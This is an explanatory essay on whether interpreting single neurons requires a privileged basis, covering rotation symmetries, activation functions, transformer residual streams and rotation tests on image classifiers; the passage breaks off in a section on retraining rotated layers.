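# Does interpreting individual neurons require a privileged basis?

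## Coordinates, directions and privileged bases

Each layer of a neural network passes a list of numbers to the next. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent. The most direct method is to take one number at a time, look at which inputs make it large, and label it. According to an influential argument, this method makes sense only where the layer has a privileged basis, meaning a set of axes that the network's architecture treats differently from all other directions.

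Suppose a researcher runs a few thousand sentences through a language model and records the list of numbers that one layer produces. The seventh number is high on French text and close to zero on everything else. The network may represent French in that position. Or it may represent French while the position itself is arbitrary, in the sense that another network could behave identically with nothing special there. Which is true depends on what the network does to the list before and after the point where she records it.

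### Activation vectors, directions and features

An activation vector is the list of numbers a layer produces for one input, and each number is a coordinate. A layer with 1,280 coordinates maps each input to a point in a 1,280-dimensional space. A direction in that space is any weighted combination of coordinates, such as coordinate 7 alone, or 0.6 times coordinate 7 plus 0.8 times coordinate 12. The input's value along a direction is the sum of its coordinates, each multiplied by its weight.

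"Feature" is harder to define. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three definitions: any function of the input, a property that humans can understand, or a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They lean towards the last, though they admit it is slightly circular. It is also awkward for asking whether neurons are the right place to look, because it already refers to neurons. Here, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a word for it.

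Elhage and colleagues also suppose that each feature has its own direction. When several features are present at once, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. Some of the evidence comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". This hypothesis could fail for some features, but most of the argument over privileged bases assumes it and is about which directions the features occupy.

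A rotation (here including reflections) is a change of axes that gives each point new coordinates but keeps all lengths and angles the same. Suppose French text adds 10 to coordinate 7 of a 1,280-coordinate layer and nothing to the others. After a random rotation, the same signal typically contributes about 10/√1280, or 0.28, in size to each coordinate, with mixed signs. Anyone who knows the rotated French direction can still read off the full 10, but a researcher who checks the coordinates one by one will find no French coordinate.

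### Linear layers have no preferred axes

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, give the simplest case in which such a rotation changes nothing that matters. Take a network with two layers of weights and no other operations:

f(x) = W₂W₁x

The activation vector in the middle is W₁x. Now pick any rotation O, multiply the first layer's weights by it, and multiply the second layer's weights by its inverse:

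f(x) = W₂O⁻¹OW₁x

The two middle factors cancel, so the output is unchanged for every input, but the activation vector is now OW₁x, with a different number in every coordinate.

For example, suppose the activation vector for a French sentence is (3, 0), and the second layer detects French by adding 1 times the first coordinate and 0 times the second, which gives 3. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees changes the vector to (2.12, 2.12). The adjusted second layer multiplies each coordinate by 0.71 and adds the results, which again gives 3 after rounding. French activates only the first coordinate in the original network and both coordinates equally in the rotated one, but no test of inputs against outputs could distinguish the two networks.

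If the researcher's layer is in a network like this one, she has still learned that the network represents French along a direction that later weights can read. This remains true after the rotation, because the direction rotates along with everything else. The rotation does change the direction's alignment with slot 7, so that alignment is specific to this particular set of stored weights. The algebra alone doesn't settle whether single coordinates in such a layer are meaningless.

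The freedom to change basis is not limited to rotations. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that when only linear operations surround a representation, as with word embeddings, multiplying by any invertible matrix M before the layer and by M⁻¹ after it leaves the network's output unchanged. Because M can stretch and shear the axes, two feature directions at right angles in one version of the network can be nearly parallel in an equivalent version. The angles between directions are therefore as arbitrary as the coordinates.

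The literature still mostly discusses rotations, for a decent reason. Standard training adds weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which looks for axes that suit low-precision storage of language models, notes that rotations leave this penalty unchanged while general invertible matrices do not. Two networks that differ by a stretch compute the same function, but weight decay generally penalizes one more than the other. Rotations also preserve the lengths of activation vectors.

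### What a nonlinearity changes

Real networks put a nonlinear function between their linear layers. The simplest common one is ReLU, which acts on each coordinate separately, leaving positive numbers unchanged and replacing negative numbers with zero. For example, ReLU turns the vector x = (1, −1) into (1, 0).

Inserting a rotation and then undoing it left the linear network's output unchanged, but doing the same around a ReLU can change the output. Rotating x = (1, −1) by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged because neither entry is negative. Rotating back gives (1, −1), whereas applying ReLU directly to x gives (1, 0). The results differ because ReLU sets each negative coordinate to zero, so its effect depends on the axes, and the rotation moved x to a point with no negative coordinates.

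No matrix applied after the ReLU can make the unrotated layer match the rotated one. ReLU sends both (1, −1) and (1, −2) to (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45° first gives (1.41, 0) and (2.12, −0.71), which ReLU sends to (1.41, 0) and (2.12, 0). No later operation can turn the single output (1, 0) into these two different outputs.

Some changes of axes, such as swapping two coordinates or tripling one, give the same result whether they are made before or after ReLU. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies the full set of allowed changes for several nonlinearities. An invertible matrix A qualifies if there is a matrix B such that applying A and then the nonlinearity gives the same result as applying the nonlinearity and then B. With no nonlinearity, every invertible matrix qualifies. With ReLU, only reorderings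 combined with positive rescalings do. With the sigmoid, which squeezes numbers into the range 0 to 1, only reorderings do. Many transformers use GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU, and *Relative Representations* (2024) reports that it similarly allows only reordering and rescaling single coordinates, without mixing them.

Godfrey and colleagues also prove that the permitted changes determine the axes. Doubling the first coordinate, which ReLU permits, turns the direction (1, 1) into (2, 1), and other rescalings would turn it into infinitely many other directions. Rescaling leaves a direction along a single axis unchanged, and reordering can only move it to another axis. So the only finite sets of directions that the permitted changes shuffle among themselves lie along the coordinate axes. In this exact sense, a ReLU layer has special axes. If the researcher's coordinate 7 is in such a layer,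 its counterpart in an equivalent network of this kind may be coordinate 12 or have a different scale, but it will still be high on French.

The algebra concerns only exact equivalence, but two experiments on small image classifiers suggest that trained networks also adapt poorly to a rotated layer in practice. Godfrey and colleagues trained a five-layer convolutional network to about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They transformed the input to one ReLU layer, froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy when the transformation was a random reordering and rescaling than when it was a random rotation. Brown and colleagues started with a 92% accurate network of the same type and worked through it one layer at a time, from the first upwards, rotating and freezing each layer and then retraining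 everything above it. Accuracy fell about as much as it would have if the frozen layers had random, untrained weights.

These results establish that the axes matter to the computation. They do not show that each axis carries one readable property, or that a network has only one good arrangement. Brown and colleagues also compared networks trained from different random starting points and found that their neurons corresponded poorly, even under the best possible reordering and in very wide networks. What training puts on the axes therefore varies from run to run, even though the architecture fixes the axes themselves.

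### Where the axes are special in a transformer

Most of the dispute concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, its embedding. That vector starts the residual stream, a running sum that every later layer reads from and adds to. Each block of layers has two parts. Attention heads compare positions in the text and move information between them. The feed-forward part, or MLP, then processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix Wᵢ to get a vector that is typically four times as long, applies a nonlinearity such as GELU to each entry, and multiplies by a matrix Wₒ to return to the width of the stream. The values just after the nonlinearity are the MLP activations. The result of the final multiplication, which is added to the stream, is the MLP output.

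Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, labelled every vector in this design as having a privileged basis or not. These labels follow from the algebra above, and the last column here shows how freely the basis can be changed at each place.

| Vector | Privileged by architecture? | Changes of axes that leave the network's function alone |
|---|---|---|
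| Tokens at the input, scores for each possible next token at the output | Yes | None of substance: each coordinate is one vocabulary entry |
| Word embeddings between linear operations | No | Any invertible matrix |
| Residual stream | No | One rotation, shared by all layers |
| Queries, keys and values inside an attention head | No | Any invertible matrix, chosen separately for each head |
| Attention pattern | Yes | None of substance: each entry is a pair of text positions |
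| MLP activations | Yes | Reordering, and with ReLU positive rescaling |
| MLP outputs | No | The same rotation as the residual stream |

The attention rows need some explanation. A head computes its attention scores by multiplying query vectors with key vectors, so applying an invertible matrix to the queries and undoing it in the keys doesn't change the scores. Similarly, applying an invertible matrix to the values and undoing it in the output matrix doesn't change what the head writes.

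If we rotate the residual stream by R, x becomes Rx. Replacing the MLP's reading matrix Wᵢ with WᵢR⁻¹ then leaves the MLP activations unchanged, because WᵢR⁻¹Rx = Wᵢx. Replacing the writing matrix Wₒ with RWₒ rotates the MLP's output, so it adds correctly to the rotated stream. Because the stream is a sum, every layer must use the same R. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) attributes this constraint to the connections that carry the stream past each layer. The rotation therefore leaves each MLP neuron the same but changes every coordinate of the vector it writes into the stream. This is why MLP activations and MLP outputs are on opposite sides of the table, although only one matrix separates them.

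The residual stream's row specifies "rotation" rather than "any invertible matrix" because a transformer normalises the stream before each read. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their spread, multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain and adds an offset. The newer RMSNorm only divides by the root mean square and applies the gains. The root mean square depends only on the vector's length, so a rotation doesn't change it, but a stretch generally does. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) say in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that any full-rank transformation of the stream would work, which is true only if normalisation is ignored.

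The gains complicate rotation because each applies to a single coordinate. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) folds the gains and the subtraction of the mean into the neighbouring weight matrices, after which any rotation gives an equivalent transformer. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) keeps the gains separate and finds that, when they differ from one another, the only remaining symmetries are reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates. Both results are correct, but the first describes the function the network computes, while the second describes its parameters as stored. The function seems the better guide to what the coordinates mean.

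Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tested whether a trained transformer's architecture favors any axes of the residual stream. They replaced the separate gains in its RMSNorm with one shared scale, which did not hurt performance, then multiplied random rotations into every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. The test loss, about 3.02 before rotation, rose on average by far less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. So the architecture favors no particular axes, even with rounding errors. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah began this work because some coordinates of real residual streams stand out, which can still happen through training.

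"Privileged" therefore needs the qualifier "by architecture". Under the 2021 definition by Elhage and colleagues, a basis is privileged when something in the architecture *encourages* features to align with the coordinates. This conflates a fact about the architecture, which the ReLU example settles, with a prediction about the effect of training. Elhage and colleagues are more careful in *Softmax Linear Units*, where they say that a coordinate-wise nonlinearity makes alignment plausible but doesn't guarantee it. A network with more features to represent than neurons may do better with features that don't align with its neurons.

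## The argument that only a privileged basis has meaningful neurons

### Where the argument comes from

After defining a privileged basis in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage and colleagues concluded that "some types of interpretability only make sense for activations with a privileged basis". For example, they said it doesn't really make sense to look at single coordinates in the residual stream, or in the queries, keys and values of an attention head. They added that researchers can study these activations in other ways, and pointed to work on word embeddings that doesn't assume the coordinates are special.

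A year later, in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues gave the reason for this claim and stated it more strongly. A change of basis can replace every coordinate of a word embedding without affecting the model, so there is no reason to expect a coordinate to differ from any other direction. They concluded that when we ask whether a neuron is interpretable, a privileged basis is "a minimal condition for the question to even make sense". They added that features often fail to align with the coordinates even in a privileged basis, and that a layer without one can still be studied through other directions, such as the gender direction found by subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "woman".

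Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* had already explained the intuition in June 2022 by comparing activation vectors to computer memory. Processors have operations that act on whole bytes, so programs tend to keep related information together in a byte. Activation functions act on single coordinates, so Olah expected them to similarly encourage one feature per coordinate. He thought this alignment would make networks much easier to reverse engineer, though he didn't think it was necessary.

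Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) call the idea the "privileged basis hypothesis" in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. They present it as a possible answer to the question of why individual neurons would ever represent individual features if a linear network can store its activations in any basis. However, they note that in many networks the features don't line up neatly with neurons. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) starts from the same question and remarks that the intuition behind the answer needs further explanation.

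Some later sources state the argument more strongly. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, write that basis directions must differ functionally from other directions "for a neuron to be meaningful", and that calling the coordinates of a non-privileged basis neurons "has no meaning". Nanda is more careful in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. He calls a basis privileged when its coordinates have some meaning that arbitrary coordinates lack, and when one can predict this from the architecture alone. He adds that a privileged basis may not be interpretable, and that a layer can have an interpretable basis without having a privileged one.

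de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, state the consequence in a form that an experiment can check. If coordinates are fully arbitrary, they write, methods that read single units "recover nothing that a random direction would not".

These texts disagree about what happens without a privileged basis. It may make no sense to ask what an individual neuron represents, or the question may make sense but researchers have less reason to expect a good answer.

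### The argument step by step

None of these texts numbers the steps, but the two papers by Elhage and colleagues support this reconstruction:

1. In some layers, one can rotate the activation vectors and adjust the neighbouring weights without changing the network's output for any input.
2. A fact about the network's computation should remain true after such a change.
3. "Coordinate 7 represents French" does not remain true.
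4. So "coordinate 7 represents French" is not a fact about the network's computation.

To test the steps of the argument, suppose a researcher finds that coordinate 7 of the residual stream in a trained transformer, A, is high on French text and close to zero on everything else. A colleague builds a rotated copy, B, by applying a random rotation R to the stream and adjusting the weights that read from and write to it, so that A and B give the same output for every input. (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tested a rotated transformer of this kind.) In B, coordinate 7 has no obvious link to French, because the rotation has spread the signal thinly over all the coordinates.

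Step 1 holds for the residual stream as a matter of algebra, but not for MLP activations, so the argument does not apply to neurons just after a nonlinearity. Nanda points out that the stored coordinates are always slightly privileged, because computers round each stored number separately and Adam, a common training algorithm, scales the update to each weight separately. He therefore thinks of privilege as a spectrum. However, the rounding error in the twin was too small to matter, and Adam affects which network training produces, not whether that network has a twin.

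The requirement that facts about the computation remain true after rotation is harder to defend. If "computation" means only the mapping from inputs to outputs, the requirement is too strict. Two programs can return the same sorted list, one by merging short lists and the other by repeatedly swapping neighbours, and anyone who asks how a program sorts wants to know which method it uses. Interpretability researchers ask the same kind of question about networks. A milder requirement is that a fact should remain true after changes that only move information around, and rotation seems to be such a change.

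Even so, a fact that doesn't meet the milder requirement can be true and useful. To use Olah's comparison with computer memory, someone who finds that memory address 7 holds the user's age has learned something about this copy of the program, even if the next version keeps the age at address 12.

Read literally, the requirement would also rule out neurons. Swapping neurons 7 and 12 in a ReLU layer, together with their weights, is a permitted change, and it can make "neuron 7 represents French" false, though "some neuron represents French" stays true. In the residual stream, a rotation can make even "some coordinate represents French" false, though "some direction represents French" stays true. The argument does seem right that a feature on a single coordinate of a ReLU layer stays on a single coordinate under every permitted change, whereas in the residual stream this depends on which weights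 happen to be stored.

Whether "coordinate 7 represents French" really fails in B depends on what "coordinate 7" means. If it means the seventh slot, the statement is true of A and false of B. But the seventh slot of A is also a direction. Write e₇ for the vector with 1 in position 7 and 0 everywhere else, so that coordinate 7 of A's activation vector x is e₇·x. The activation vector in B is Rx. Because rotations preserve lengths and angles,

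(Re₇)·(Rx) = e₇·x

So reading B along the direction Re₇ gives exactly the number that coordinate 7 gives in A, for every input. Interventions carry over as well. Suppose she sets coordinate 7 of A to zero, and A stops continuing French text in French. Removing the component along Re₇ from B's activation vector gives

Rx − (e₇·x)Re₇ = R(x − (e₇·x)e₇)

which is A's edited vector after rotation. B therefore stops continuing French text in French too. Everything she learned about coordinate 7 of A, except its position, is true of a direction in B.

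The conclusion in step 4 is therefore too strong. The French direction responds to the same inputs and has the same effect on outputs in both networks, although its position differs. Whether coordinate 7 is interpretable also has an answer in both networks, yes in A and no in B. But the researcher has no reason, before she looks, to expect a network like A.

The colleague could also choose the rotation deliberately. For any direction in the stream, some rotation puts it on coordinate 7. If a layer represents 1,280 features along 1,280 directions at right angles to each other, a single rotation puts each feature on its own coordinate. Every coordinate is then interpretable, although the architecture still privileges none of them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues write that a representation whose features all lie along coordinates "requires a privileged basis". That claim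 is logically wrong, though it may be a reasonable prediction about what training will produce.

### Three necessity claims and a sufficiency claim

A layer might need a privileged basis for questions about its individual neurons to make sense, for those neurons to be a promising place to look, or for the layer to be interpretable at all. Separately, a privileged basis might be enough to make the neurons interpretable. Sources differ on these claims.

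| Claim | Who states it | Who denies it or reports evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Well-posedness: without a privileged basis, it makes no sense to ask whether a single coordinate is interpretable | Elhage and colleagues in 2021 and Elhage and colleagues in 2022, on their literal wording; Bereska and Gavves | Nanda, by implication |
| Expectation: without a privileged basis, there is no reason to expect single coordinates to be more readable than random directions | Elhage and colleagues in 2022; Elhage, Lasenby and Olah; Brown and colleagues | de Varda and colleagues, from measurements on trained language models |
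| Interpretability at all: without a privileged basis, nobody can interpret the layer | None of them | Elhage and colleagues in 2021; Elhage and colleagues in 2022; Nanda |
| Sufficiency: with a privileged basis, single neurons will be interpretable | None of them | Elhage and colleagues in 2022; Black and colleagues; Bereska and Gavves; Nanda |

The well-posedness claim is false of coordinates, as networks A and B show. It is true of neurons, but mostly by definition, because Elhage and colleagues say in the 2022 paper that they typically reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates in a privileged basis. Bereska and Gavves seem to follow the same usage when they object to calling other coordinates neurons. If the claim were true of coordinates, rotation tests would also make no sense, because they compare the scores of a layer's own coordinates with those of randomly rotated ones, which requires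 every coordinate to have a score. Perhaps "make sense" is shorthand for "be worth asking of this direction and not of some other". That is a fair point, but it is the expectation claim rather than the well-posedness claim.

#### Why expect nothing special of a coordinate?

Twin B shows that the same function is compatible with a different set of coordinates, but this does not by itself establish the expectation claim. The researcher's expectations should depend on how likely training was to produce A and how likely it was to produce B.

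In an idealised case, training is equally likely to produce a network or a rotated copy of it. Suppose the starting weights are drawn independently from one Gaussian centred on zero, training uses plain gradient descent, and the normalisation has a single shared scale. Rotated starting weights are then exactly as probable as the originals, and rotating them rotates every later update in the same way. The French direction is therefore equally likely to point anywhere after training.

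In 1,280 dimensions, a randomly placed French direction is very unlikely to line up with any coordinate. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. The chance that the French direction's cosine with coordinate 7 is above 0.5 or below −0.5 is less than one in 10⁸⁰. Even the best aligned of the 1,280 coordinates would typically have a cosine of only about 0.1 with the French direction, so a French signal of size 10 would add about 1 to that coordinate.

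Brown and colleagues make a stronger claim, that an individual neuron in a rotation-invariant representation carries no significant information. The claim holds in the idealised case if "significant" means more information than another direction would carry. If no comparison is meant, the claim is false, because coordinate 7 of A carries plenty of information about French.

Real training departs from the ideal. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) lists initialisation, normalisation, regularisation, the optimiser and the structure of the output layer as possible sources of special axes, besides the activation function. The expectation claim is therefore a default that evidence from a particular network can overturn.

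Elhage, Lasenby and Olah reasoned that an arbitrary basis should spread even a large feature thinly across its coordinates. They therefore took the coordinates that stand out in real residual streams as a sign that something in the model or its training was breaking the symmetry, and looked for the cause. De Varda and colleagues later found that the stored axes of 12 language models do slightly but consistently better than random rotations of them.

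Bird's experiments also separate the privileged axes from the stored coordinates, which are the same in most networks. He trained small image autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then rebuild it, using activation functions that he designed to single out other directions. One network had 24 neurons and 48 privileged directions. After training, the activations clustered around the privileged directions, and he saw no alignment with the stored coordinates where the two differed. So the nonlinearity gives the reason to look along an axis, and a researcher who inspected Bird's networks one stored number at a time would have been looking in the wrong places. The networks were small, and he deliberately excluded other sources of special axes, so the result is weak evidence about how strong the effect is in a large transformer.

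"More readable than a random direction" can also mean two things. De Varda and colleagues distinguish convergence from content. An axis converges if it also appears in other systems, such as a network with different random starting weights, another architecture or a brain. It has content if it lines up with a property that people can name, such as sentiment or grammatical number. An axis could recur in every model without anyone knowing what it tracks, so finding convergence does not show that the axes are readable. An axis could also track sentiment in one model and never appear in another.

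They also argue that single coordinates can be meaningful even though many units in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. A polysemantic unit can still favour particular information more than a random combination of all the units would. Polysemanticity makes it hard to give each coordinate a single label, but it doesn't show that the coordinates are arbitrary.

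#### Can anyone interpret a layer without a privileged basis?

The argument's originators have said from the start that a representation can be interpretable without a privileged basis, and they give the gender direction in word embeddings as an example. They require only something weaker than alignment with coordinates. *Toy Models of Superposition* lists properties that a representation might have, from decomposability (it splits into features that one can understand independently) to having every feature on a coordinate, and calls decomposability the most important. Olah likewise thinks it essential to break activations into parts that one can understand separately, but the parts don't have to be neurons.

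A privileged basis is useful because it gives researchers a candidate decomposition of the activations before they have seen any data. In an MLP layer with 5,120 neurons, they have 5,120 directions to try. In the residual stream they have to find the directions first, for example with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to read a labelled property from activation vectors. Nanda mentions extracting an interpretable basis from the weights by dimensionality reduction, but warns that retraining the model might lead the same technique to a totally different basis. That would make the technique less reliable, but it wouldn't make the directions it finds meaningless.

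*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, uses the word "directions" confusingly. It describes the directions in the residual stream as "not especially meaningful" because the stream has, to a first approximation, no privileged basis. It then reports that learned directions in the same stream were easier to interpret than the model's MLP neurons, based on a manual inspection of 50 of each. The two statements are compatible only if "directions" in the first one means the stored coordinates. On that reading, the study is a clear counterexample to the idea that a layer needs a privileged basis to be interpretable.

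#### Is a privileged basis enough?

Nobody in this literature claims that a privileged basis is enough to make neurons interpretable, and the 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues already contained evidence against it. They were optimistic about MLP neurons because the activation function should encourage features to align with them, they outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, and information doesn't have to pass through them to reach later layers. In practice, they found it much harder to form hypotheses about these neurons than they had hoped, except for neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

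People do hold the weaker claim that a privileged basis makes interpretable neurons more likely. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* refines this claim for ReLU layers. The hypothesis is that neurons that tend to be active while the others are inactive are more interpretable, and that these neurons form the privileged basis. If that is right, being in a ReLU layer is not enough to make a neuron a good candidate for interpretation, and the algebra that treats all the layer's coordinates alike leaves out a difference that matters to the researcher.

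Even if a privileged basis makes neurons more likely to be meaningful, most of them may still be uninterpretable. Black and colleagues show a neuron in GPT2-Medium, an early language model from OpenAI, that responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to prepositions such as "of" and "in". This neuron is in a privileged basis and may well track commas better than a random direction would, but it would still be hard to say in a word or two what it represents.

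## Rotation tests on image networks, with and without activation functions

If the argument about privileged bases is right, single coordinates should be easier to interpret than random directions where an activation function acts on each coordinate, but not elsewhere. Image classifiers are good for testing this because people can see what a picture contains and have labelled the contents of many thousands of pictures.

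### How the test works

A rotation test has four steps:

1. Run the network on a data set and record one layer's activation vectors.
2. Score every coordinate for readability, for example by checking how well it tracks labelled concepts.
3. Draw a random rotation Q, multiply every recorded vector by it, and score the new coordinates in the same way.
4. Compare the two sets of scores, ideally over several draws of Q.

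Researchers draw Q by filling a square matrix with independent Gaussian random numbers and then making its columns perpendicular and of length 1, which makes every orientation equally likely. Each coordinate of the rotated vector Qx is x's value along one random direction. For a layer with 256 coordinates, the test therefore compares the 256 original coordinate directions with 256 random ones.

The rotation changes the axes used for analysis without changing the network. Because the rotation is reversible, the rotated vectors contain the same information as the originals, and any difference in score comes from how that information is oriented relative to the axes.

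Researchers can also rotate part of the way. In two dimensions, if Q turns the axes by 60 degrees, Q^0.5 turns them by 30. If a layer's own axes are special, the score should fall steadily as the exponent rises from 0 to 1.

The test compares the coordinates with random directions, not with the best directions in the layer, so the coordinates can score higher and still be a poor choice. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* reports that in one 256-neuron layer of an image classifier, directions found by clustering the activation vectors scored as more interpretable than the neurons. A gap of this kind also appeared in untrained networks, so a high score doesn't prove that training created a feature in that direction.

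### Top images and labelled concepts

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made an early comparison of individual neurons with random directions, using a handwritten-digit classifier and AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For each neuron or direction, they found the held-out images that activated it most. Each set of images seemed related, whether it came from a neuron or a random direction. They concluded that the basis formed by a layer's neurons is no better than a random one for inspecting the layer.

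This conclusion rests on visual inspection, without a score, and it is easy to see patterns in digits. Szegedy and colleagues described one neuron as sensitive to an upper round stroke or a lower straight one, and one random direction as sensitive to an upper straight stroke or a lower round one. With only ten digits, the images that most activate any neuron or direction are likely to look alike, and a description with an "or" in it can fit many sets of images.

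Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested that conclusion quantitatively in *Network Dissection*. They combined several image collections into a data set labelled with 1,197 concepts, such as lamps, car wheels, kitchens, stripes and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. A neuron in a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every location in an image, so it produces a map of activations. For each neuron, they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of locations across the data set, and used the area above the threshold to predict where a concept appears. A neuron's score for a concept is the overlap between that area and the labelled area, divided by the total area the two cover. They counted a neuron as a detector if its score for at least one concept was above 0.04.

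For example, suppose a neuron's area covers 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 5,000, and 300 pixels are in both. The score is 300/5,700, or about 0.053, so the neuron counts as a lamp detector. The threshold is low, though Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds leave the ranking of networks unchanged. They summarised a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts for which it has at least one detector.

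In an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, randomly rotating the last convolutional layer, which has 256 neurons and a ReLU, reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%. With partial rotations, the number fell gradually as the rotation increased. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number fell in both.

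The two methods give different results partly because they measure different things. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the images where a direction peaks. The overlap score also falls when a direction is high where the concept is absent or low where it is present. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, one combination of neurons after a rotation had top image patches that consistently showed heads, but it overlapped less with heads across the whole data set than the best single neuron did. So a random direction can easily have top images that look alike without tracking a concept that people can name.

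The overlap score has a weakness too, because it gives no credit to a direction that tracks something outside the 1,197 concepts. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features* provides a little evidence that doesn't depend on that list. It replaces human judgment with an automatic measure of how similar a direction's top five images are to each other. The sum of two neurons usually scored lower than the better of the two did alone, although a good fraction of pairs scored higher. This is a demanding comparison for the pairs, and a sum of two neurons is much closer to the axes than a random direction is. Still, the result suggests that Szegedy and colleagues might have seen a difference between neurons and random directions if they had measured it.

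A ReLU doesn't determine how many readable neurons a layer will have. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of the scene classifier with batch normalization, which rescales and shifts each neuron's values using statistics from the current batch of images. Accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell significantly, even though both networks have ReLUs and therefore the same privileged axes. The researchers suspect that batch normalization makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training, but since batch normalization treats each neuron separately, it isn't obvious why it would have this effect.

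### Removing the activation function

Bau and colleagues showed that neurons can be more interpretable than random directions, but every network in their rotation test had a ReLU at the layer they rotated. We therefore can't tell from their result whether the ReLU was responsible. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment on networks with and without an activation function at that layer.

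Godfrey and colleagues used ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. Like a transformer, a ResNet keeps a running sum to which each block of layers adds its output. Unlike a transformer, the standard ResNet applies a ReLU to the sum after each addition, so the coordinates of the sum are neurons. They also trained a modified ResNet-50 without this ReLU but kept the activation functions inside the blocks. The third network they tested was a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network with no activation function on the sum. All three networks had learned to classify ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Godfrey and colleagues scored the coordinates the same way as Bau and colleagues and rotated them by increasing amounts.

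| Network | Activation function on the running sum | Number of coordinates that match a concept, as rotation increases |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | Falls |
| Modified ResNet-50 | None | Stays the same |
| ConvNeXt | None | Rises |

The modified ResNet-50 gives the clearest support for the argument. Its blocks read the sum only through convolutions that mix all the coordinates, so the weights can compensate for any rotation, much as they can in a transformer's residual stream. As the argument implies, its coordinates did no better than random directions. Both networks without the ReLU also had far fewer matching coordinates before rotation. We should expect this if the ReLU draws features towards the axes, because without it a coordinate would match a concept only about as often as an arbitrary direction does.

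This comparison calls for some caution because Godfrey and colleagues trained the modified network themselves, for 88 epochs, but took the ordinary ResNet-50's weights from a public library, so the two may differ in their training as well as in the ReLU. The modified network reached 76.1% accuracy, so it isn't a bad classifier. But it is a single network, and a low initial count leaves less room for a drop.

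The ConvNeXt result is harder to interpret. If the network's coordinates were arbitrary, rotation should leave the count roughly unchanged, but the count rose, so the coordinates matched concepts less often than random directions did. One possible reason is that the coordinates aren't arbitrary. Each ConvNeXt block begins with a depthwise convolution, which filters every coordinate separately with its own weights. This operation is linear, but rotating the coordinates before it generally gives a different result from rotating them afterwards. The architecture therefore treats the coordinates differently from other directions, which gives the ConvNeXt a privileged basis even without an activation function on the sum. On this reading, the ConvNeXt is an example of a privileged basis whose coordinates are less readable than random directions, and it doesn't test what happens without a privileged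 basis.

The count may also have risen without any new concept becoming readable. Suppose one coordinate in a 768-coordinate layer tracks sky with a strength of 100, while all the others have values of around 1. After a random rotation, the sky signal contributes about 100/√768, or 3.6, in magnitude to every coordinate, and everything else contributes about 1. Around half the coordinates would then be high for sky images, and the rest low. The number of sky detectors would go from one to several hundred, although the layer still detects only sky. Godfrey and colleagues don't establish whether something like this happened, but the possibility is a reason to count distinct concepts rather than coordinates.

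They also found that the count rose with rotation for a convolutional layer inside a block of the modified ResNet-50, a result they call surprising. In a standard ResNet-50 block, a ReLU directly follows each of the first two convolutions but not the third. If they rotated one of the first two, the result is evidence against the prediction.

The image results support the expectation claim as a default. Neurons in ordinary ReLU layers beat random directions by a wide margin, and in the best-controlled comparison this advantage disappeared when the ReLU was removed. But that second finding rests mostly on one modified network and one scoring method. The image results also don't settle the question for language models, where de Varda and colleagues found a small advantage for the stored axes.

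### Rotating a layer inside the network

A rotation test changes the recorded activations after the network has run. Researchers can also insert the rotation into the network, freeze everything up to that point and retrain the later layers. The results depend on where they insert the rotation.

Zhou and colleagues rotated the output of AlexNet's last convolutional stage, after the ReLU and a pooling step, and retrained the three layers above it from scratch. Accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without a rotation. The next layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, which can learn to undo the rotation.

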